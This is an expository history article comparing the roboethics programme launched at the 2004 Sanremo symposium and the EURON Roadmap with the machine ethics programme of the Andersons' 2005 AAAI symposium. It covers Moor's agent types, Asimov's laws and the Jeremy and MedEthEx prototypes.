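# Roboethics and machine ethics: the 2004 Sanremo symposium and the 2005 AAAI symposium

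## Two programmes and the question that separates them

In January 2004, at a symposium in Sanremo, Italy, the Italian roboticist Gianmarco Veruggio launched roboethics as the applied ethics of the people who design, manufacture and use robots. The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson launched machine ethics as a field at an American symposium in November 2005. Machine ethics is the study of how to make machines behave ethically towards people and other machines, and the Andersons proposed to do this by giving machines ethical principles to act on. When a robot may do harm, roboethicists ask what its makers and users ought to do, while machine ethicists ask how the robot itself can work out what to do.

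Anderson and Anderson, in *Machine Ethics*, an essay collection they edited in 2011, describe a demonstration video of a simple mobile household robot that sets and gives reminders. It asks the woman it looks after whether she has taken her medicine, asks to see the empty pillbox, and then lectures her on the importance of taking it. A relative is watching via the internet, and nothing in the video suggests that the woman knows. When the robot later announces her favourite television programme, she has company and sends the robot away, and it replies that she doesn't love it any more.

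A roboethicist would examine the conduct of the people involved and ask whether the manufacturer should have included the video link, whether the relative should have asked her first, and whether anyone should sell a vulnerable person a machine that talks about love. Someone working in machine ethics would ask what the robot itself should do next, such as how hard it should press a competent adult about a pill, or what it should do if keeping its promise to tell her when the programme is on interferes with a more important duty.

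Applied ethics is the branch of ethics that deals with practical questions in a particular field, such as medicine or engineering. Its subjects are people with work to do, so roboethics can get along without a theory of what a robot is. Veruggio (2006), in *EURON Roboethics Roadmap*, a list of ethical problems and recommendations by field of robotics, gave his target as "the human ethics of the robots' designers, manufacturers and users". He looked about ten years ahead, and over that span he thought it premature to discuss robots with consciousness, free will or a sense of dignity. (EURON, which funded the meeting behind the Roadmap, was the European Robotics Research Network, part of the European Commission's research programme of the time.)

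People in machine ethics cannot put the robot's nature aside so easily, because they want the robot to choose. A moral agent is a being or system that can do right or wrong. Philosophers disagree about whether it must also be conscious, free or responsible, and if it must, a robot may never qualify. The Andersons aim lower, for a machine that can pick the right action and justify it by citing a principle. They think a machine can do this without being something anyone could blame. In the interview *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), Susan Leigh Anderson used the philosopher James Moor's terms to describe their work. She and her husband try to build "explicit ethical agents", machines that represent ethical principles and use them to choose their actions. They do not claim to build "full" ethical agents, Moor's term for agents like human beings.

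The two programmes overlap. A bank's engineers consider who could lose money if a cash machine pays the wrong person, and they build the machine accordingly. Moor called such a machine an implicit ethical agent because its designers have constrained it to behave well, though it represents no ethical principle. Building it responsibly is a matter for roboethics, but its ethical behaviour also makes it relevant to machine ethics.

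The Andersons argue for going further because designers can anticipate everything a cash machine might do, but not every situation that a robot caring for an old person will meet. Having a human supervise the robot's every move would defeat the purpose of making it autonomous, so the robot itself needs ethical principles to act on. The Andersons concede that this works only where people agree on the right answer, and they advise against autonomous machines in areas where ethicists disagree. Some researchers in their own field, including Bruce McLaren, were uncomfortable with letting machines make ethical decisions at all.

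### Asimov's Three Laws

Both questions are much older than 2004. Isaac Asimov set out his Three Laws of Robotics in "Runaround", a story published in *Astounding Science Fiction* in March 1942. A robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect its own existence unless that conflicts with either of the other two. Asimov's manufacturers build the laws into every robot's "positronic brain", so a reader can take them as a safety standard for a company or as a decision procedure for a robot, and the subject later divided along roughly these lines.

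Researchers in machine ethics often bring up Asimov's laws in order to reject them. An early example is *Towards the Ethical Robot* (Gips, 1991), in which the computer scientist James Gips quoted all three and added, "These are laws for slaves." He wanted robots that behave more like ethical people. In the interview with Anderson and colleagues, Susan Leigh Anderson objects mainly to the fixed ranking, under which the top law always takes priority. She follows the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that every duty is *prima facie*, meaning that it binds unless a stronger one overrides it in the case at hand. Michael Anderson gave the example of a robot's duty to maintain itself, which is at the bottom of Asimov's list. That duty should sometimes come first if nothing else is pressing, but not if the robot's user might come to great harm in the meantime.

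### The road to roboethics

The immediate background to roboethics was alarm. In 2000 Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired*. He warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans an endangered species, and he called on people to give the dangerous technologies up. Veruggio (2005), in *The Birth of Roboethics*, cited Joy together with Joseph Rotblat, the nuclear physicist and Nobel laureate, who feared robots that could copy themselves without control. Veruggio thought such worries justified, if sometimes too dramatic. What he took from them was a point about timing. Nuclear physicists and genetic engineers had faced the ethics of their work only under the pressure of shocking events, by which time the public in many countries wanted the work halted or strictly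 controlled. Roboticists could start sooner. (The Andersons read Joy too, and offered machine ethics as a more realistic answer than giving the technology up.)

The other source was the theologian José Maria Galvan, of the Pontifical University of the Holy Cross in Rome, who worked with Paolo Dario, a roboticist at the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in Pisa. At a 2001 workshop on humanoid robots in Tokyo, Galvan spoke about the ethical dimension of technology, which he called "technoethics". Dario gave an engineer's reason for the interest. He observed that industrial robots had gone to trained technical users, whereas engineers now had to build machines that cooperate with people, which is a very different activity.

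Galvan presented technoethics again in 2002 at the International Conference on Robotics and Automation. This is the main conference of the Robotics and Automation Society of the IEEE, a worldwide professional body for electrical and electronics engineers. The society's magazine published his article "On Technoethics" in December 2003. Technoethics covered all technology, and Veruggio's programme narrowed the scope to robots.

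Later accounts credit Veruggio with coining the word "roboethics" in 2002, but in the Roadmap he claimed that it was first used officially at Sanremo in 2004. Both dates could be right if the word circulated informally for two years before the symposium, though only the 2004 date is tied to a public event.

### The road to machine ethics

The phrase "machine ethics" is much older. It appears in "A Question of Responsibility", a 1987 article by the science writer M. Mitchell Waldrop in *AI Magazine* (Vol. 8 No. 1). The magazine belongs to AAAI, a scientific society for artificial intelligence research. AAAI then stood for the American Association for Artificial Intelligence and now stands for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence.

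Waldrop reasoned that intelligent machines will embody values whether or not their programmers intend it, so people should think about those values explicitly. He wrote that they might need "a theory and practice of machine ethics", in the spirit of Asimov's laws. The computer scientist Jaime Carbonell had shown how a hierarchy of goals could steer a program's reasoning, and Waldrop suggested that some of those goals might be ethical. The hard part would be defining the ethical concepts precisely. He expected people to learn something about their own morality in the attempt, because a computer has no concept of right and wrong and they would have to explain all of it.

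Gips gave the idea a more technical shape. He presented his paper at a workshop in Florida in May 1991, and it came out in a book in 1995, the date that later writers usually give. He went through the main families of ethical theory and considered what a robot would need in order to follow each one. To judge actions by their consequences, it would need four things:

- a description of the present situation;
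- a way of generating possible actions;
- a means of predicting the situation that each action would produce;
- a measure of how good that situation would be.

The fourth is the ethical part. Gips wrote the measure as a weighted sum, Σ wᵢpᵢ, where pᵢ is the pleasure, happiness or well-being of person *i* and wᵢ is that person's weight. The weights determine the morality. An egoist gives himself a weight of 1 and everyone else 0, an altruist gives himself 0 and everyone else a positive weight, and a utilitarian gives everyone the same weight. Giving extra weight to people who are badly off is one reply to the objection that utilitarians would let a few suffer for a larger total.

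Gips saw a tremendous measurement problem here, since nobody knows how to express happiness in units that add up across people. He was more hopeful about rules. He considered ten rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, which include bans on killing, causing pain and deceiving, and a requirement to keep promises. But rules can conflict, as when a robot makes a promise and then finds that keeping it would cause someone pain. Gips pointed to Ross's prima facie duties as a common way of thinking about such conflicts, but he had no workable procedure for deciding which duty should take priority. The Andersons later set out to develop one.

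Gips also noted a "more 'traditional' topic" of computers and ethics, the ethics of building and using computer systems. Thirteen years before Sanremo, he had drawn almost the same distinction that later separated machine ethics from roboethics.

Others carried on in the same direction. In *Artificial Morality* (1992) the philosopher Peter Danielson wrote programs to play games such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other, even though both do better by cooperating than by betraying each other. He argued that programs with moral constraints, such as a willingness to cooperate with suitable partners, could outperform purely self-interested ones. In 2000 Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser discussed a "Moral Turing Test", named after Alan Turing's proposal to test a machine's intelligence through conversation. As the Andersons describe it, a machine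 would pass if it gave correct answers to ethical dilemmas and could justify them. The test measures only performance, so it doesn't settle whether the machine is conscious or free. From 2002 Iva Smit and Wendell Wallach organised workshops in Baden-Baden, Germany, on ethical decision-making in humans and machines.

### Chronology, 2001 to 2007

| Date | Roboethics | Machine ethics |
|---|---|---|
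| 2001 | Galvan speaks on technoethics in Tokyo | |
| 2002 | Veruggio coins "roboethics", by later accounts | The Baden-Baden workshops begin |
| January 2004 | Sanremo symposium | |
| 2004 | The IEEE Robotics and Automation Society sets up a technical committee on roboethics | |
| July 2004 | | The Andersons and Chris Armen present "Towards Machine Ethics" at an AAAI workshop |
| April 2005 | The IEEE committee holds a workshop in Barcelona | |
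| November 2005 | | AAAI symposium on machine ethics |
| February–March 2006 | EURON meeting in Genoa | |
| July 2006 | Roadmap, release 1.1 | *IEEE Intelligent Systems* devotes a special issue to machine ethics |
| 2007 | | The Andersons publish a report on the 2005 symposium |

For 2004, it is partly true that the two programmes emerged together, as the table suggests. "Towards Machine Ethics" came out about six months after Sanremo. In it the Andersons and their colleague Chris Armen argued that machines were becoming autonomous enough, and their behaviour ethically significant enough, that at least some of them needed an ethical dimension. They discussed why to add one, whether it was feasible and what good it would do, and described prototype systems.

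The two events were very different in scale, however. Veruggio had two days of debate among philosophers, jurists, sociologists, anthropologists and roboticists. The Andersons and Armen had seven pages in AAAI's *Agent Organizations*, the papers of a workshop on how to organise groups of interacting programs. AAAI put theirs in a session on adaptation, next to one on how software agents can monitor themselves. The other contributors wrote about such things as sensor networks and terrorist recruitment. Machine ethics did not get a meeting of its own until November 2005, nearly two years after Sanremo. (The gap between the main events could have looked much smaller. In April 2005 Veruggio still expected the EURON meeting to take place that October, in Rome.)

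Machine ethics comes first if the two programmes are ordered by when their ideas appeared. Waldrop used the phrase "machine ethics" in print fifteen years before the usual date for "roboethics", and Gips had sketched the technical problem by 1991. Michael Anderson told interviewers that he and Susan Leigh Anderson conceived their project at the turn of the century, when most people regarded it as science fiction, but he was speaking some twenty years later, so his recollection cannot settle who came first. The question behind roboethics was not new in 2004 either, because computer ethicists had long studied what people ought to do with computers, and what was new that year was mostly the organising.

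There is little sign that either programme grew out of the other. The Andersons introduced machine ethics by contrasting it with computer ethics. Veruggio did know of the idea that machines might have ethics of their own. His Barcelona paper quoted J. Storrs Hall, a writer on nanotechnology, who argued that people have a duty to give their machines consciences. In the Roadmap, Veruggio acknowledged papers on giving moral values to robots' decisions, but chose to start with the ethics of humans.

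## Roboethics from Sanremo to the EURON Roadmap

### The symposium at Villa Nobel

Veruggio's symposium took place on 30 and 31 January 2004 at Villa Nobel in Sanremo, the house where Alfred Nobel spent his last years. Veruggio organised it as president of Scuola di Robotica (the School of Robotics), a non-profit association in Genoa. His partners were Dario and Galvan, the two men behind technoethics. Dario ran the Arts Lab in Pisa, and Galvan directed a pontifical institute of theology in Rome.

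The organisers were good at publicity. Their concluding report, Scuola di Robotica's *Primo Simposio Internazionale di Roboetica* (2004), records that they announced the event at the Italian Senate nine days beforehand and that Italy's president, Carlo Azeglio Ciampi, sent a telegram of support. Hirochika Inoue, a founder of humanoid robotics in Japan, led a Japanese delegation. The American speakers included Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and Sidney Perkowitz, who writes about robots. Some talks on the second day dealt with robots in medicine and in the care of disabled and old people. In the report, the organisers wrote more about their patrons, press office and gala dinner than about the speakers' arguments.

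At the closing round table, Kazuo Tanie, a Japanese roboticist who was then president of the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society, proposed that the society create a committee on the subject. Henrik Christensen, the coordinator of EURON, proposed a workshop. Both proposals went ahead, probably because each man led the organisation whose help he was offering.

For the debate itself, the best evidence is a short summary of what the anthropologist Daniela Cerqui observed there, which Veruggio included in his Barcelona paper the following year. She found three attitudes to ethics:

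- Some participants were not interested. They regarded their work as strictly technical and saw no social or moral responsibility in it.
- Some cared about short-term questions, such as whether robots respect social conventions and help old people.
- Some thought about the long term, and especially about the gap between rich and poor countries. They wondered whether the rich ones should develop robots differently, so that the poor ones would get more use out of them.

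The summary gives no numbers, so it cannot show how common each attitude was. It includes two criticisms: people in the short-term group judged robots "good" or "bad" by the present values of industrialised countries, as if those values held everywhere, and even the long-term group never openly asked what the robots were for. Veruggio left out both criticisms when he reprinted the three attitudes in the Roadmap.

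### The IEEE committee and the Genoa Atelier

The Robotics and Automation Society set up its technical committee on roboethics later in 2004, with Dario, Arkin and Tanie as first co-chairs. They were to promote discussion among researchers, philosophers and ethicists and support shared tools for managing ethical issues in robotics research. On 18 April 2005 they held a workshop in Barcelona during the society's main conference.

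In his paper for the workshop, Veruggio sorted the problems by their effects on society. He expected robots to take jobs, and he feared that people could become addicted to them, which would be more dangerous than addiction to television or the internet. He thought companies might patent intelligent machines so heavily that many people could not afford them, and that war would cost far less if nobody had to worry about human life. Lawyers would have to work out who is responsible when a robot acts or fails to act.

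Christensen's idea for a EURON workshop became the Roboethics Atelier, which EURON agreed in 2005 to fund. Scuola di Robotica had applied for the funding with the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna and LAAS, a French government laboratory. The Atelier took place in Genoa instead of Rome, from 27 February to 3 March 2006.

*Roboethics* (Veruggio and Operto, 2006) describes how Veruggio and his colleague Fiorella Operto prepared the meeting. They chose people who had taken part in earlier events on technoethics or roboethics, had a "cross-cultural attitude" and were interested in applied ethics. Each participant wrote a main contribution on his or her own specialism and a few others on further topics, even unfamiliar ones. This was a sensible way to get a document written in a week, but roboticists who saw no ethical side to their work, whom Veruggio most needed to persuade, were unlikely to be there.

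### How the Roadmap works

More than 50 scientists and scholars contributed to the Roadmap, which has 42 pages in release 1.1. More than half of it is preparatory material, in which the Genoa group summarised the main ethical theories, listed international declarations and codes of conduct, and set out 13 principles for roboethics, including human dignity, privacy, informed consent and responsibility towards the biosphere. The group also adopted the precautionary principle, under which people should guard against a threatened harm even before scientists have fully established its cause, but added that precaution should not paralyse research.

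The group could not agree on what a robot is, or at least did not try to. Veruggio set out four views side by side:

- Robots are only machines, however sophisticated, and roboethics is a kind of engineering ethics.
- Robots have an ethical dimension because technology is part of what distinguishes humans from animals. This was Galvan's view. He saw humanoid robots as symbolic devices that people make to extend their own powers and to do good.
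- Robots can be moral agents without having minds. The philosopher Luciano Floridi held that an agent needs only to be able to act for good or evil, and may lack free will, mental states and responsibility.
- Robots will become a new species, morally better than human beings. This came from J. Storrs Hall.

The group didn't have to choose among the four views because it looked ten years ahead and focused on human conduct. People who hold any of them can agree that a surgical robot should not break down during an operation.

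The practical part divides robotics into eight fields, mostly following an existing EURON research plan. For each field, the group listed benefits, problems and recommendations.

| Field | Some of the problems | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | Unpredictable behaviour, loss of jobs, emotional attachment | Rules on safety, security, records, identification and privacy |
| Industrial robots | Loss of jobs, unreliable equipment | Welfare policies and education to help workers into new jobs |
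| Household robots and intelligent homes | Privacy, liability, addiction | Newer safety standards, privacy laws, checks on the mental health of lonely users |
| Networked robots | Hackers, privacy, liability, unpredictable teams | Newer standards for fault tolerance |
| Outdoor robots | Over-exploitation of the planet, conversion to military or terrorist use | Research on the effects on nature |
| Health care | Cost, fatal breakdowns in surgery | Joint committees with bioethicists, high reliability |
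| Military robots | Unpredictable behaviour, liability, stress on soldiers | Public debate, critical thinking by scientists, working groups on international rules |
| Education and entertainment | Children's confusion of real and imaginary, attachment to sexual robots | Robotics in schools, monitoring by psychologists and consumer groups |

The recommendations often leave problems unaddressed. Networked robots raise questions of hacking, privacy and liability, but the group proposes only to update the standards for fault tolerance. Nearly all the problems the group lists for health care are technical or financial. The list omits informed consent, although it is one of the group's 13 principles. The group also dropped a worry from Veruggio's Barcelona paper that robotic surgery might shift attention from the patient to the technology. The gap between rich and poor countries appears in a general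 list of issues but not among the problems of any field. In Cerqui's terms, this is mostly short-term ethics.

### Humanoid robots

The group discussed humanoids most fully because a humanoid combines almost all the features of other robots, and so raises almost all their problems. They reasoned that a robot that works among people has to learn about its surroundings, including how to tell a person from an object. It also has to learn from the results of its own actions, partly by trial and error. Its behavior will then depend on its experience as well as its original program, so its designers will sometimes be unable to predict what it does.

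If designers cannot predict a robot's behaviour, they cannot promise that it is safe, and after an accident they may be unable to explain what went wrong. A criminal might also take control of the robot and change how it behaves. The group wanted standards committees to set up working groups, which would study possible international rules for commercial robots on five points:

- **Safety:** operators should be able to limit a robot's autonomy when nobody can guarantee that it will behave correctly.
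- **Security:** hardware and software keys should prevent inappropriate or illegal use.
- **Traceability:** a recorder like an aircraft's black box should document what the robot does.
- **Identifiability:** robots should have serial numbers, as cars do.
- **Privacy:** encryption and passwords should protect the sensitive data that a robot needs or collects.

These measures complement each other, and none of them depends on whether the robot has a mind. The operator can restrain a robot before it does harm. If it does harm anyway, an investigator can identify it from its serial number and use the black box to find out what happened.

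The safety rule is hard to apply, however. If nobody can fully predict what a learning robot will do, nobody can guarantee that it will behave correctly, so taken literally, the rule would require operators to restrict every such robot all the time. Someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and the group suggested neither a threshold nor a way to set one.

The black box raises a different problem, because a recorder in a household robot also records the household. Encryption controls who can read the recording, but people still have to decide whether to make it. The group listed "privacy vs. traceability of actions" among the issues that different cultures may settle differently, but did not discuss it further.

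They had less to propose about jobs, or about people who become attached to humanoids or feel subordinate to them, and recommended only that engineers learn to monitor the long-term effects of their work. They also wanted roboticists to promote the spirit of the World Robot Declaration, which participants at a robot fair in Fukuoka, Japan, had signed in February 2004. The declaration forecasts that robots will be partners to human beings, help them physically and psychologically, and contribute to a safe and peaceful society, but it gives engineers little guidance on what to do.

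### Military robots

The recommendations on military robots are far less substantial, even though Veruggio had cited military use as one of the urgent problems that justified starting with human ethics. The group considered intelligent weapons, robot soldiers and human soldiers with powered exoskeletons. The benefits it listed included fewer deaths, at least for the army that has the robots, and unemotional behaviour that might be "more ethical than humans". It weighed these against the confusion of a battlefield, the unpredictability of machines that learn, and the question of who is liable for crimes.

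The EURON Roadmap's three recommendations for military robots were to promote public debate, to encourage critical thinking among scientists on military projects, and to create working groups on compliance with international regulations. It did not recommend a black box for armed robots or an operator who can limit their autonomy, though it recommended both for commercial humanoids. This is odd, because it listed unpredictable behaviour as a problem for both kinds of robot, and such behaviour is surely worse in a machine that carries weapons. In the introduction, Veruggio also worried about the use of military robots against people who have none, but the list of military problems omits this.

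Veruggio later took a much firmer position on military robots, which he and Operto discussed at length in *Ethical and societal guidelines for Robotics*, an interview given five years after Sanremo. He argued that only human beings can be morally responsible, so only they should decide whether other people live or die. He also argued on engineering grounds that robots could not distinguish enemies from friends or bystanders as well as people can, that every program has bugs, and that an enemy might hack a robot and take it over. He thought that giving robots a "license to kill" was too grave a decision for any one country, and he called for an international debate. The Roadmap's military section would have been among its strongest if the Genoa group had included these arguments.

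### The limits of the Roadmap

Veruggio called the Roadmap preliminary and incomplete. He said it was not a declaration of principles, because nobody had given the people in Genoa the authority to issue one. The Roadmap is not binding, and it defines a "recommendation" as advice that is "neither legally nor morally binding", a definition the group borrowed from a European Commission study of codes of conduct.

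Robot makers did have rules to follow. *Ethical Regulations on Robotics in Europe* (2008), a paper from an EU-funded research project, reported that only a few ethical regulations dealt explicitly with robots, but that a vast number of others might apply to them. Roboticists lacked guidance on how general rules apply to their machines, and the Roadmap could have helped with this without being binding.

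Its more serious weakness is the lack of a method for ranking the 13 principles when they conflict. An engineer deciding whether to put a black box in a household robot will find both privacy and social responsibility on the list, but nothing about which should take priority. The group recognized the problem and wrote that codes of conduct should include guidelines for reconciling principles that contradict each other. They gave the example of a profession whose autonomy conflicts with the public's demand for accountability, and referred readers to UNESCO's 2005 declaration on bioethics.

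In a column for The Engineer, a British trade magazine, Veruggio explained why he had not given firm answers. He was responding to reports that South Korea's government was drawing up an ethical charter for robots. He wrote that a charter should contain answers to questions, and that people in roboethics were "still in the phase of identifying the real questions". Until they had identified them, they could simply apply the precautionary principle and the guidelines of existing professional bodies.

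This is a reasonable defence of a first attempt. As the group noted, robotics had not yet had a scandal or a disaster, so they had few real cases to learn from. The defence is weaker for conflicts they had already identified, such as the one between privacy and traceability. It also fits poorly with Veruggio's argument that roboticists should start early, because identifying questions early helps only if somebody also answers them early.

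### Release dates and follow-up

Some writers date the Roadmap to 2006 and others to 2007, because it came out in stages. Veruggio and Operto (2007), in *The Roboethics Roadmap*, a set of conference slides, gave this timetable:

- Release 1.0 went to the Atelier's participants in May 2006.
- Release 1.1 went to selected scholars and scientists in September 2006.
- Release 1.2 went out widely through internet forums in January 2007.
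- Release 1.3 was for the official presentation in Rome in April 2007, at the Robotics and Automation Society's conference.

The cover of release 1.1 is dated July 2006 and marked "restricted circulation", so the group probably finished it in July and sent it out in September. In his 2006 conference paper, *The EURON Roboethics Roadmap*, Veruggio reported that more than 50 further experts from Europe, the United States and Japan were interested in commenting. The later consultation seems to have changed little, since the slides for Rome have the same eight fields, 13 principles and disclaimers as release 1.1, and one slide still has the phrase "this 1.0 release".

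The Roadmap ends with four recommendations to European institutions and roboticists, which had mixed results. It called for a special interest group on roboethics inside EURON. *The Quest for Roboethics* (Capurro, 2011), a survey that the philosopher Rafael Capurro kept updating until 2020, lists a session on ethical, legal and societal issues on EURON's day at a robotics meeting in March 2010. It also lists a topic group on such issues in euRobotics, a later European association, and three workshops on them that euRobotics held in Edinburgh in 2017. European roboticists therefore got something like the group the Roadmap called for, but later and in a different organisation.

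The second recommendation was to build an international community on the model of bioethics committees. The IEEE committee continued, with Veruggio as a co-chair, and Capurro lists a fourth workshop on roboethics in Shanghai in May 2011. Workshops keep people in touch, but they can't advise a hospital or a government as a standing bioethics committee can.

The group also wanted the European Group on Ethics, which advises the European Commission, to take up roboethics, but there is no clear sign that it did so because of the Roadmap. The last recommendation was to promote public discussion. Veruggio did a lot of this himself in articles and interviews, though its effect is hard to measure.

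The proposals for humanoids were more specific, and progress on them was slow. In the interview five years after Sanremo, Veruggio was still calling for a "huge effort" by standards committees, and for new laws on liability and on how robots move in workplaces and public spaces. Others soon began to write their own principles. PT-AI's *Policy Documents & Institutions*, an online list of policy documents on robotics, includes the 2010 "Principles of robotics" by the EPSRC, a British research funding agency.

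The Roadmap's classification outlasted its recommendations. In the handbook chapter *Roboethics*, Veruggio (2008) gave a detailed list of sensitive areas based on the Roadmap and left deeper analysis to further studies. The IEEE committee also used the Roadmap's eight fields, and Capurro's survey lists them under the committee's name in their original order, from humanoids to "edutainment".

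## Machine ethics at the 2005 AAAI symposium

The Andersons and Chris Armen chaired the symposium on machine ethics from 4 to 6 November 2005, at a hotel in Arlington, Virginia. It was one of eight symposia that AAAI held there that weekend. The three chairs also contributed a paper to another of them, which dealt with AI in the care of old people.

Writers on technology and ethics had mostly asked how humans should use machines, and occasionally how humans should treat them. The organisers pointed out that in all this work only the humans did ethical reasoning. As in their 2004 paper, they called for "adding an ethical dimension" to at least some machines. They suspected that fear of intelligent machines is really fear of machines without ethics. They hoped that anyone who tried to program an ethical theory would find faults in it that philosophers had missed.

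Because so many people regarded machine ethics as science fiction, the Andersons deliberately kept to practical problems. In the 2021 interview with Anderson and colleagues, Michael Anderson listed three things that the project had originally set out to show:

- Machines can behave in ethically important ways long before anyone builds a fully autonomous one.
- A computer can represent ethics and compute with it.
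- Ethical principles can guide what an autonomous machine does.

### Moor's kinds of ethical agent

James Moor presented a paper on the nature and importance of machine ethics, in which he sorted machines by the part ethics plays in their behaviour. He merged two of his categories for publication the following year. Moor (2007) explained the remaining four in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*.

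| Kind of agent | What qualifies it | Moor's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical-impact agent | Its actions help or harm people, whether or not anyone intended this | A watch that helps its owner to be on time; robot camel jockeys in Qatar, which reduce the need for slave boys |
| Implicit ethical agent | Its designers built in automatic responses for safety or security | Aircraft systems that warn pilots when they are near the ground |
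| Explicit ethical agent | It applies general ethical principles to various situations and can resolve conflicts between them | Asimov's fictional robots |
| Full ethical agent | It makes ethical judgements and also has consciousness, intentions and free will | Normal adult humans |

Moor allowed that implicit and explicit agents may sometimes differ only in degree. He wanted researchers to aim for explicit agents, because he thought full agents were too ambitious, at least for the time being, and settling for implicit ones would mean being "content with too little". The scheme is still in use. Czyszczoń (2025), for example, examined whether it can help regulators under the European Union's AI Act.

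The Andersons preferred explicit agents partly because such agents could cope with situations that nobody foresaw. They also argued that a machine that has merely learned to give correct answers cannot explain why they are correct, and that people will want an explanation before they trust it. Moor agreed that a robot's justifications would be the best evidence of its competence, because people disagree too much about ethics to mark its answers right or wrong.

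He added that even if a robot were very good at deciding what a woman should have for her next meal, she could still reasonably want to decide for herself. But he thought a robot might have distributed aid more fairly and efficiently than officials did after Hurricane Katrina.

### The symposium papers

AAAI (2005) published 19 papers from the symposium. Some were about Asimov's laws, the legal status of machines and other general questions. The contributors who wanted to build an ethical machine disagreed mainly about where it should get its ethics.

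Selmer Bringsjord, Konstantine Arkoudas and Paul Bello wanted people to write a robot's ethical code in deontic logic, a formal language for obligation and permission. A computer could then prove that the robot takes only permissible actions and that it performs every obligatory one, except where obligations conflict. They thought such proofs might be the best way to establish trust. They left the content of the code open, so a robot could be proved to obey its code and still behave badly if the code was bad.

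The philosopher Tom Powers hoped to derive the ethical code itself from logic. Immanuel Kant held that people should act only on rules, or "maxims", that they could want everyone to follow. In *Deontological Machine Ethics* (2005), Powers suggested that a machine could test a maxim for consistency and so classify an action as forbidden, permissible or obligatory. The machine would also have to check each new maxim against those it had already accepted. If two maxims contradict each other, it's hard to see why the machine should keep the older one just because it came first.

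Bruce McLaren worked from past cases. His program Truth-Teller compares two dilemmas about whether to tell the truth and lists the reasons that apply to both, to only one, or more strongly to one. Another program, SIROCCO, takes a new problem in engineering ethics and retrieves the past cases and principles that seem relevant, though it did this less well than an ethics review board. McLaren designed neither program to reach a verdict because he thought ethical problems were too ill-defined.

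Marcello Guarini used cases too, but he trained a neural network on them. Each case involved killing or letting someone die and was labelled acceptable or unacceptable. The trained network gave plausible answers about new cases but could not give reasons for them. Guarini concluded that a machine also needs principles, for instance to identify the morally important difference between two similar cases.

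Rafal Rzepka and Kenji Araki, who were interested in household robots, distrusted rules made by ethicists. They proposed that a robot should search the web for what people say about an action and its usual consequences, count the favourable and unfavourable words, and follow the majority. They reasoned that most people behave ethically without having studied ethics. But what people write online may not reflect how they behave, and the Andersons expected users to demand better than average conduct from a robot.

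### Jeremy, the utilitarian program

The Andersons and Armen described prototypes based on two ethical theories. They named one of them Jeremy, after the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who thought that ethics involved "moral arithmetic". (Anderson and Anderson date Jeremy to their 2004 workshop paper.) Jeremy applies hedonistic act utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one likely to produce the most net pleasure, counting everyone equally. For each possible action, the calculation is:

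**Total net pleasure = Σ (intensity × duration × probability)**

The sum covers everyone the action affects. Intensity runs from +2 for great pleasure to −2 for great displeasure, duration can be in days, and probability is the chance that the person will feel the pleasure or displeasure. The action with the highest total is right, and if two actions tie, they are equally right. This is the sum Gips wrote down in 1991, with equal weights for everyone and a way to estimate each person's pleasure.

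In an invented example, action A would mildly please one person for two days and greatly displease another for one day. Action B would mildly please one person for one day.

| Action | Pleasure | Displeasure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, with a 0.5 probability of harm | 1 × 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 | −2 × 1 × 0.5 = −1.0 | 0.6 |
| A, with a 0.6 probability of harm | 1 × 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 | −2 × 1 × 0.6 = −1.2 | 0.4 |
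| B | 1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 | none | 0.5 |

Action A is right if the probability of harm is 0.5, but action B is right if it is 0.6, so a small change in the guessed probability can change which action is right.

The guesses are also rough. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes a simplified version of Jeremy that leaves out duration and accepts only the probabilities 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. A user who put the probability of harm at 0.6 would have to choose the nearest option, 0.5. Without duration, action A scores 0.8 − 1.0 = −0.2, so B scores higher even at the lower probability of harm.

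The Andersons thought that a machine could follow utilitarianism at least as well as a person with the same information, because people tend to estimate instead of calculating, favour themselves and their friends, and overlook some options. But they doubted the theory itself. They wanted an ethical theory to be consistent, complete, practical and in agreement with the intuitions of expert ethicists. Utilitarianism can meet the first three requirements but not the last, because it can permit killing one unimportant person to save five important ones.

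### Ross's duties and the problem of conflict

For the other prototype the Andersons turned to W. D. Ross, who listed seven prima facie duties:

- **Fidelity:** keep promises.
- **Reparation:** make up for wrongs one has done.
- **Gratitude:** return favours.
- **Justice:** treat people as they deserve.
- **Beneficence:** do the most good.
- **Nonmaleficence:** do the least harm.
- **Self-improvement:** develop one's own abilities.

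Because Ross separated doing good from avoiding harm, he could make the duty to avoid harm the stronger one. This explains why it is wrong to kill one person to save five.

Like the rules Gips considered, however, these duties can conflict, and Ross left such conflicts to intuition. The Andersons objected that people could then do whatever they liked and claim that the duty that supported their choice was the most important. Without a procedure for settling conflicts, they argued, Ross's theory could fail all four of their requirements, including consistency, since the same action could be judged both right and wrong.

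Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, listed the Andersons' contribution to the symposium as a learning model, based on prima facie duties, for applying informed consent. The Andersons proposed learning how to settle conflicts between duties from cases on which ethicists already agree. They borrowed this idea from the philosopher John Rawls, who recommended going back and forth between principles and particular cases, adjusting the principles until they fit.

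In *Do machines have prima facie duties?*, Lucas and Comstock (2015) argued that the Andersons beg the question against utilitarians by starting from Ross's theory. The Andersons prefer it partly because it allows for "needed exceptions", but a utilitarian would dispute that those exceptions are needed.

### How MedEthEx learned a rule

The Andersons and Armen developed this idea in MedEthEx, a program that advises health-care workers. They began with an adviser because it could deal with a narrow range of problems, people could supply the information it needed, and a human would still make the final decision. They chose medicine because they thought ethicists agree more there than in other fields.

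MedEthEx deals with one kind of dilemma, in which a competent adult has refused a treatment and the health-care worker can either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The duties at stake are nonmaleficence, beneficence and respect for the patient's autonomy. A decision is fully autonomous if the patient understands the situation and is free enough from outside pressure and internal constraints such as pain or irrational fear.

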